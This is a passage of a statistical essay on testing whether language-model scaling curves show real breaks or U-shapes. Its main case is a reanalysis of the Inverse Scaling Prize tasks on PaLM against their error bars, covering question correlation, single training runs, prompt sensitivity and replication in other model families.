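The researcher first fits the S-curve and the broken line to the real data and records how much better the broken line fits. She then assumes the fitted S-curve is true and generates new scores from it, with noise of the right size at each point. She fits both curves to the new scores, searching for the break point again, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of simulated datasets in which the broken line fits better by at least as much as it did on the real data.

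Repeating the search on the simulated data matters because a false break can then turn up there the same way it could in the real data. *Segmented correspondence curve regression model for quantifying reproducibility of high-throughput experiments* (2018) also simulates the null distribution of its change-point test, because exact critical values are hard to derive.

She should then repeat the simulation with data generated from the fitted broken line. If the two sets of results overlap heavily, the study has little power to tell the curves apart.

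Physicists have also used simulated data to test how well they can tell a real signal from noise by eye. Grosso and colleagues describe a program from the 1960s called GAME, which hid a real histogram among a hundred simulated from a smooth curve. The first experimenter to use it picked out two simulated histograms as significant and dismissed all the others, including the one that showed his own data. A researcher who sees a threshold in a scaling plot could mix that plot with others simulated from the S-curve and ask colleagues to pick out the real one.

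### Why five sizes are too few

Both curves have four adjustable constants, so five points leave almost nothing with which to test either. Take an S-curve that climbs from 25% to 95%, with a steepness of 1.5 per step and its midpoint at the fourth of five equally spaced sizes. A broken line with a break between the second and third sizes gives exactly the same scores:

| Size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
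|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth S-curve | 25.8 | 28.3 | 37.8 | 60.0 | 82.2 |
| Broken line | 25.8 | 28.3 | 37.8 | 60.0 | 82.2 |

Even perfect measurements at these sizes could not show which curve is right. The curves match exactly there because this S-curve is symmetrical around the fourth size. For most sets of five scores, the best fits would differ, but often by less than the noise.

Testing more model sizes would help, particularly near the supposed break. For a model trained exactly at the break, the broken line predicts a score of 30% and the S-curve predicts 33%, a gap that takes well over a thousand questions to detect reliably. At a sixth size, the S-curve predicts 92% and the broken line predicts 104%, which is impossible, so a broken line would need a second bend to fit the top of the range.

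Estimating the width of the rise is often more informative. An S-curve covers the middle 80% of its climb over a distance of 4.39/k, which is 2.9 steps in this example, or a 25-fold increase in scale if neighbouring sizes differ by a factor of three. A confidence interval for this width shows how sudden the change could be, without requiring a choice between a curve with a corner and one without.

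### A break in time

The research organisation Epoch AI has applied break-point analysis to AI progress over time rather than scale. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score per model. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* covers 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and keeps the 17 that set a new record. It fits a broken line with each of 5,000 possible break dates and selects the date with the smallest squared error. That date was 8 April 2024, when the rate of improvement rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year.

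When Epoch AI resampled the data, the 90% intervals were wide, running from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the break and from 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up. The broken line beat a straight line on AIC (43.6 against 48.8) and BIC (47.0 against 50.4), two standard scores that penalise extra constants and for which lower is better. The AIC values imply that the break reduced the squared error by about 42%. With 17 points, an ordinary F-test that counts the break date as one more constant would give a p-value of about 0.03. That test assumes independent errors, which is doubtful here because each model enters the series only by beating the previous record.

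The analysis also didn't compare the break with a smooth alternative, such as exponential growth, as Epoch AI acknowledges. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) made that comparison by fitting eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and measuring how well each predicted later scores. Three of four measures of capability showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best fit on those three used one line for models trained to reason at length before answering and another for other models, but several smooth accelerating curves also did well. The fourth measure, based on machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before the reasoning models.

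The evidence for faster progress is therefore stronger than the evidence for a break on a particular date. If the two separate lines are right, the apparent break may simply mark when a new kind of model appeared.

### What one training run per size leaves out

All the scaling-curve tests described so far can show that the trained models differ. But with only one training run at each size, they can't show that size caused the difference, because random variation between runs could also have produced it.

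Training-run noise can change the test's result substantially. In the version of the three-model example in which the models agreed closely, the p-value for a dip was 0.04. If the true accuracy of repeated runs at each size has a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of the fall rises from 1.8 to 3.4 points and the p-value rises to about 0.28.

A researcher who has no estimate of the noise between training runs can instead report how large it could be with the result still significant. Here the dip is significant only if the standard deviation between runs is below about a third of a point. Readers can compare that limit with the variation measured on similar models and benchmarks.

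### Replication as a test

A second experiment has an advantage over any reanalysis of the first because the researcher knows where to look before seeing the new data. If the first study found a dip at 3 billion parameters, the second can test that size alone, with no need to correct for searching across many sizes. Grosso and colleagues recommend this approach in physics, with a broad search for anomalies followed by a specific test on independent data. They quote the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld, who estimated in 1968 that his field was producing at least 100,000 potential bumps a year and considered any but the strongest "only a call for a repeat of the experiment".

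A replication can rule out only the sources of noise that it varies. Testing the same models on new questions of the same kind can show whether a fall in score came from the particular questions sampled, but not whether it came from random variation between training runs. This is the least expensive replication because the models already exist. It should include enough questions to detect a smaller fall than the original, since the fall is likely to shrink through regression to the mean.

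Repeating the training with new seeds tests for training-run noise. Because the fall is predicted before the second study, the ranking test described earlier can be one-sided, which halves its lowest possible p-value to 0.05 with three new runs at each size and 0.014 with four. These counts should exclude the original runs, which prompted the test. If the results at one size are bimodal, three or four runs are too few.

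Testing a second model family helps show whether the shape extends beyond one developer's data and design. A dip at a similar size is weak support on its own, because if the second family's true curve were flat, noise would put the score at any given interior size below both its neighbours one time in three. The second dip therefore has to pass a significance test too. It should also be measured on different questions from the first, because a few odd questions can produce the same dip in both families.

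If a dip doesn't appear in a second model family, it may still be real in the first, because differences in training data and design can shift or remove a real change. The result does limit how general the claim can be. Failing to find the dip in new runs of the original recipe is stronger evidence against the claim, provided the replication had enough runs and benchmark questions to detect it.

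## Do the published U-shaped curves hold up against their error bars?

The best-known U-shaped scaling curves come from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a 2022 contest that offered money for tasks on which larger language models do worse. *Inverse Scaling*, the organisers' paper, reports 99 submissions over two rounds. Eleven won third prizes, and none met the standard for a second or grand prize.

Each submission needed at least 300 examples, and the organisers recommended about 1,000. When accuracy is near 50% and two models are tested on separate samples of 300 examples, the comparison has 80% power only if the true change is at least about 11 points. With 1,000 examples per model, the minimum is about 6 points.

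Contestants developed their tasks on public models such as GPT-3. The organisers then ran the tasks on private model series from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win by picking examples that GPT-3 happened to get wrong. This check was useful but not fully independent, because the private results also counted towards the prizes. The judges looked for a roughly steady fall in scores, so a task whose scores fell and then recovered was less likely to win.

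Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested the 11 winning tasks on Google's PaLM models, which had played no part in the selection. (Jason Wei also led the paper that defined emergent abilities.) The largest PaLM model used 2,530 zettaFLOPs of training compute, where one zettaFLOP is 10²¹ operations. That is about 4.5 times as much as any model in the contest. Wei and colleagues called six tasks U-shaped, four inverse and one positive. These are the accuracy scores, in percent, with the contest's original prompts:

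| Task | What it requires | Questions | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeQA | Answering questions that contain "not" | 300 | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 |
| Sig Figs | Rounding to significant figures | 20,897 | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 |
| Memo Trap | Giving a famous quotation a new ending | 936 | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 |
| Hindsight Neglect | Judging a bet by its odds, not its outcome | 315 | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 |
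| Modus Tollens | Recognising a valid argument | 1,236 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 |
| Resisting Correction | Repeating a sentence without fixing its error | 7,344 | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 |
| Into the Unknown | Choosing the more informative new fact | 1,824 | 50.4 | 49.6 | 36.0 | 36.7 |
| Pattern Matching Suppression | Breaking a repeated pattern | 1,428 | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Redefine | Using a symbol's new meaning | 1,244 | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 |
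| Repetitive Algebra | Solving an equation after misleading examples | 1,000 | 22.0 | 39.9 | 44.6 | 90.6 |

The first six are the U-shaped tasks. The eleventh task, Prompt Injection, uses loss instead of accuracy, and the published averages are not enough to calculate its standard errors. Its loss rose from 0.3 to 1.8 and then 2.2, before falling to 1.7. Wei and colleagues call the task inverse, although that final drop in loss is an improvement.

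### Changes measured in standard errors

The models always chose the option with the highest probability, so answer noise plays little part. If we treat each score as coming from its own independent sample of questions, dividing each change by its standard error gives:

| Task | 1B to 8B | 8B to 62B | 62B to 540B |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeQA | +0.6 | −4.4 | +2.9 |
| Sig Figs | −6.3 | −24.2 | +72.4 |
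| Memo Trap | −9.4 | −1.2 | +4.2 |
| Hindsight Neglect | −7.4 | +6.9 | +13.0 |
| Modus Tollens | 100% to 0% | +41 | +9.9 |
| Resisting Correction | −32.9 | +5.4 | +9.1 |
| Into the Unknown | −0.5 | −8.4 | +0.4 |
| Redefine | −3.6 | −4.1 | −6.3 |
| Repetitive Algebra | +8.8 | +2.1 | +25.2 |

With all four models included, each of the six U-shaped tasks has both a significant fall and a significant rise, which simple question-sampling noise can't explain. The error bars also support two of the inverse labels. The final rise on Into the Unknown is only 0.4 standard errors, and the 0.1% on Pattern Matching Suppression is one or two correct answers out of 1,428.

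NeQA has the weakest rise of the six, with a one-sided p-value of 0.002. The rise only just remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for 11 tasks with two possible turning points each.

A paired comparison would be better because the four models answered the same questions, but it needs question-by-question results. The scores alone still limit how often two models' answers can differ. On NeQA, the two largest models' answers must differ on between 11% and 69% of the questions, so the rise is between 2.3 and 6.1 standard errors. The fall is at least 3.5 standard errors. For Into the Unknown, the final rise would be significant only if the two largest models' answers differed on about 40 or fewer of the 1,824 questions, which is unlikely for models of such different sizes.

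### Removing the smallest model

The PaLM model with 1 billion parameters was trained on 40 billion tokens and the other three on 780 billion. On a plot against parameter count, the first step of each curve therefore combines the effects of a larger model and almost 20 times as much data.

Without that model, only two of the six tasks, NeQA and Sig Figs, keep a clear U. Scores on Modus Tollens, Hindsight Neglect and Resisting Correction only rise. On Memo Trap, the fall shrinks to 2.5 points, or 1.2 standard errors. That fall could be significant in a paired comparison, but only if the 8B and 62B models gave different answers to fewer than about 140 of the 936 questions.

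The smallest model can arguably be kept if the axis is training compute, because both more parameters and more data then count as scale. Wei and colleagues also plot their results against compute. But the first step on that axis is a 150-fold increase, compared with about 8-fold and 9-fold for the next two, so the curve shows that performance fell somewhere in that gap, but not where or how suddenly.

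The smallest model also shapes the paper's opening plot, which averages the ten accuracy tasks. The averages are 52.7%, 36.5%, 40.3% and 55.9%, so without the first point the curve only rises. Modus Tollens alone accounts for 10 of the 16 points lost between the first two models. Without that task, the averages are 47.5%, 40.5%, 38.4% and 53.6%, which leaves a 2-point dip at 62 billion parameters even if we also drop the 1B model. That dip is the average of changes on individual tasks that range from −17 to +25 points, so it is poor evidence about what would happen on other tasks.

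### Many questions with little variety

The standard errors above assume independent questions, an assumption that fails badly for Modus Tollens. A typical question gives the statements "If John has a pet, then John has a dog" and "John doesn't have a dog", and asks whether it follows that John doesn't have a pet. The correct answer to all 1,236 questions is "Yes". A reader pointed this out in a comment on *Inverse Scaling Prize: Second Round Winners*, the organisers' announcement, and *Inverse Scaling* acknowledges it as a limitation.

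The correct answer to every question in this task is "Yes", so a model that always answers "Yes" scores 100% and one that always answers "No" scores 0%. PaLM's fall from 100% to 0% could therefore come from a single change in its default answer, in which case the 1,236 questions provide little more evidence than one question would. If half the arguments were invalid, a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%.

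Sig Figs has over 20,000 questions, but they are all rounding problems, divided into ten or more parts. Suppose there are ten parts of equal size, and the changes from the 8B to the 62B model have a correlation of 0.07 between questions in the same part. By the formula for grouped questions, the standard error would be about 12 times as large, and the fall would shrink from 24 standard errors to 2. The rise is much more secure, since shrinking it to 2 standard errors would take a correlation of about 0.65. Both values are plausible, since templates of school mathematics problems had a correlation of 0.74 in Qiu's study.

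NeQA probably has less of this problem. It takes questions from an existing science test and uses a simple rule to insert "not" after "is", as in "A beagle is not a type of _____?" The underlying questions differ, but the results cover only this one form of negation.

### The same questions with other prompts

Wei and colleagues also repeated the tests with one worked example in the prompt. They ran one version with an example drawn at random for each question and another with the same example throughout. NeQA kept its U in both. The three larger models scored 56.0%, 34.7% and 52.7% with random examples, and 54.7%, 32.7% and 61.7% with the fixed one. So the shape doesn't depend on one exact prompt, although the questions and training runs stayed the same.

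On Sig Figs, the fall from 8 to 62 billion parameters shrank from 11.0 points to 3.2 in both versions. With ten equal parts, a correlation of only 0.005 would reduce that fall to 2 standard errors. The U on Into the Unknown instead became clearer. With a randomly drawn example, its scores were 50.8%, 24.3% and 47.9%, a much clearer U than several of the six in the headline count.

The choice of example mattered most on Pattern Matching Suppression. The largest model scored 24.4% with random examples and 0.2% with the fixed one. The standard error of the difference is about 1 point, so the gap is more than 20 standard errors. That choice also determines whether the curve counts as U-shaped or inverse.

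The dip on NeQA disappeared when the example included step-by-step reasoning and the models had to reason before answering. The three larger models scored 52.7%, 69.3% and 89.0%. Whether performance on NeQA is U-shaped therefore depends on the prompt as well as the models.

### Falls and recoveries in other model families

The other model series in *Inverse Scaling* partly replicate the result. FeedME, in the table below, is GPT-3 with further training on highly rated answers.

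| Task | Fall in other series | Recovery in other series |
|---|---|---|
| NeQA | Gopher, GPT-3 and Anthropic models | FeedME |
| Sig Figs | Most series, but not Chinchilla or OPT | None reported |
| Memo Trap | Every series | Slight, in OPT |
| Hindsight Neglect | Every series | Signs in OPT and FeedME |
| Modus Tollens | Every series in the contest | None reported |
| Resisting Correction | Most larger models | Signs in OPT, Gopher and Chinchilla |

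The falls are much better replicated than the recoveries. This is partly because the contest rewarded tasks with steady falls, and the other model series stopped at about a fifth of the compute of the largest PaLM model.

These results change the conclusion for Hindsight Neglect, where PaLM's drop from 46.7% to 20.0% is probably a real effect of scale, even though the smallest model had less data. In the other series, scores started near chance and fell below it at around 10 zettaFLOPs of training compute. PaLM's drop fits that pattern because it falls between the 1B model, which used 0.24 zettaFLOPs, and the 8B model, which used 37. The three larger models alone don't show the fall because all of them are past it.

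The amount of compute at which scores recover is less consistent. PaLM's scores had begun to recover at the 62B model, which used 290 zettaFLOPs, while the DeepMind series, which reached over 500, still showed strong inverse scaling. Compute alone therefore doesn't reliably predict where the bottom of the U falls, and differences in data or model design must matter too.

In *Emergent Inabilities?*, Michaelov and Bergen (2023) tested ten of the tasks on eight sizes of Pythia, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They used eight checkpoints from each training run and fitted a regression of accuracy on model size, training tokens and their interaction. Accuracy fell clearly on Hindsight Neglect, Memo Trap and Pattern Matching Suppression. There was no clear pattern on NeQA and Sig Figs, the two tasks with a clear U among the larger PaLM models.

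That is weak evidence against those two curves. The largest Pythia model used about 22 zettaFLOPs, less than PaLM's 8B model, so it may be too small to show the fall. A straight-line regression also isn't designed to detect a U. Even the clear falls are less certain than their p-values suggest, because the regression treats the 64 results per task as independent, though they come from only eight training runs.

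Michaelov and Bergen found that larger Pythia models generally did better on Resisting Correction, and that only the largest got worse late in training. The drop in scores on that task is therefore less general than the contest results alone suggest.

### One run of each PaLM model

PaLM's standard errors do not include variation between training runs, because Wei and colleagues had only one run at each size. The rise on NeQA would still be significant if the standard deviation between runs were below about 2.9 points. The fall on Sig Figs would still be significant if that standard deviation were below about 4.0 points, assuming the questions are independent.

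The repeated 7-billion-parameter runs described earlier had standard deviations of about 0.2 to 2.2 points on ordinary benchmarks. If scores on the contest tasks varied as little, both U-shapes would hold up. But they may vary more, because a model can often follow either of two competing rules on these tasks, such as obeying the word "not" or ignoring it. In the earlier grammar experiment, where models faced a similar choice, some training runs succeeded and others failed. The PaLM model at the bottom of the NeQA curve could be an unlucky run of that kind.

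Scores on these tasks can also change abruptly within one training run. The contest organisers tested Anthropic models at 15 points during training, and scores on Modus Tollens "flipped multiple times" at every model size. The final scores in a plot therefore depend on whether each run stopped before or after a flip. This doesn't show how PaLM behaved, but it is a good reason not to use an ordinary benchmark to estimate training-run noise on these tasks.

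Scores on Hindsight Neglect and Memo Trap fell in several independently trained model families, so the left side of the U on those tasks is harder to attribute to one bad run. The rise on Sig Figs has much less support of this kind because it appeared only in PaLM.

### The distractor-task explanation

Wei and colleagues suggest that each contest task contains a true task and an easier distractor task. On NeQA, the distractor is answering the question as if "not" were missing. On Sig Figs, it is rounding to decimal places instead of significant figures. In their account, small models can do neither task, so they guess. Medium-sized models learn the distractor and score worse than chance. Large models learn to ignore it, and their scores recover.

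Hindsight Neglect fits this account well. The prompt gives examples in which good bets win and bad bets lose, then asks about a bet whose outcome doesn't match its odds. PaLM's scores start at 46.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, fall to 20.0% and then climb to 88.3%.

The other tasks fit this explanation less well. On NeQA, the largest model's 40.0% is still 3.5 standard errors below chance, so at most it has begun to ignore the distractor. The largest model is also below chance on Memo Trap. On Resisting Correction, the smallest model scored 92.6%, so it was not guessing. *Inverse Scaling* proposes a different cause for that task, that larger models correct the error because they have stronger expectations about what normal text looks like.

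Wei and colleagues call their explanation speculative and did not test it. They note that measuring the distractor task separately would be an imperfect test because the two tasks may share skills. For NeQA, a researcher could at least ask the same questions with and without "not". If the explanation is right, the 62B model's errors should be mostly on questions it answers correctly without "not". Finding this pattern would help explain the fall, but it would not show that another training run would have the same dip.

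### Two scores in the wrong places

An early version of Wei and colleagues' paper reported that two of the contest's four first-round tasks were U-shaped. The correct number was three. Wei had accidentally swapped the 62B scores for NeQA and Hindsight Neglect, and he noticed only when he reran the tests for the next version. With the final table's numbers, the swap would have had this effect:

| Task | 8B | 62B, correct | 62B, swapped | 540B |
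|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeQA | 46.3 | 29.0 | 44.8 | 40.0 |
| Hindsight Neglect | 20.0 | 44.8 | 29.0 | 88.3 |

The swap turns NeQA's U-shaped curve into a steady fall across the three larger models, so a copying mistake hid one of the final paper's two clearest U-shapes in an earlier version. The mistake moved each swapped score by 15.8 points, about four standard errors of the difference between two models on a test of this length. Confidence intervals would not have revealed the mistake, because they would have been centred on the wrong scores.

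Wei and colleagues disclose other corrections. The first version of their paper used modified prompts. A later one used contest data with an error that made Redefine scores appear to fall with scale in the tests with one example, but the corrected scores were flat. Another version gave the wrong number of training tokens for the Anthropic models.

The total number of U-shaped tasks also changed between versions. A commenter on the second-round announcement quotes an earlier version that counted nine among the accuracy tasks, but the final paper counts six. The authors deserve credit for these disclosures, which show why rerunning an evaluation is useful even when its scores have no answer noise. Publishing the question-by-question results would let other researchers catch such mistakes too.

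### Tests on newer models

*Inverse Scaling* reports an early test of a more capable model, GPT-4, which scored nearly perfectly on Modus Tollens and Repetitive Algebra and did well on Into the Unknown. On Hindsight Neglect, accuracy fell across three GPT-3 sizes and GPT-3.5, then rose to 100% for GPT-4. But on Memo Trap, GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model, so PaLM's recovery on that task did not carry over to GPT-4.

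The organisers are unsure whether GPT-4 belongs on the same curve as the earlier models. Its size is unknown, and one commenter on the announcement asked whether its developers had trained it to avoid the mistake in Hindsight Neglect, and suggested that future contests keep half their tasks secret. Later models may also have been trained on the released questions, which would make it hard to attribute a rise in scores to scale.

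In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) ran nine of the tasks on Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3. All three scored above 98% on Modus Tollens. Most scores on Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra were near perfect, and most trends across the nine tasks were flat or rising. On Memo Trap, however, Claude Sonnet 4 did worse when it reasoned before answering.

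However, Gema and colleagues varied how long each model reasoned, not its size. Their results show that capable models can now do several of these tasks, which fits an eventual recovery. The results can't show whether medium-sized models in the same families would score lower than both smaller and larger ones, or whether more parameters caused the recovery.

Newer papers still use the old curves as examples. *Agentic Large Language Models* illustrates inverse scaling with the fall in Hindsight Neglect scores at around 10 zettaFLOPs. The fall is well supported for models of that period, but it no longer predicts how larger models perform.

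Saxena and colleagues compare their vision-language results with Wei and colleagues' U-shapes. They found that 87% of the 171 curves they had flagged for inverse scaling were non-monotonic. Twenty of the curves come from Molmo 2, which has only two model sizes, so they cannot show a recovery after a fall. Of the other 151, all but two or three were non-monotonic. Noise around a flat or rising trend would give almost the same result, because a curve selected for one fall has several other steps on which it can rise.

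A proper retest would use a current open-weight family with at least five or six sizes, each trained on the same data, and several training runs at the sizes around the dip. It would need new questions with varied wording, correct answers balanced across the options, and several prompts fixed in advance. For NeQA, 2,000 new questions would reduce the standard error of the difference between two models from about 3.9 points to 1.5, even without pairing their answers by question.
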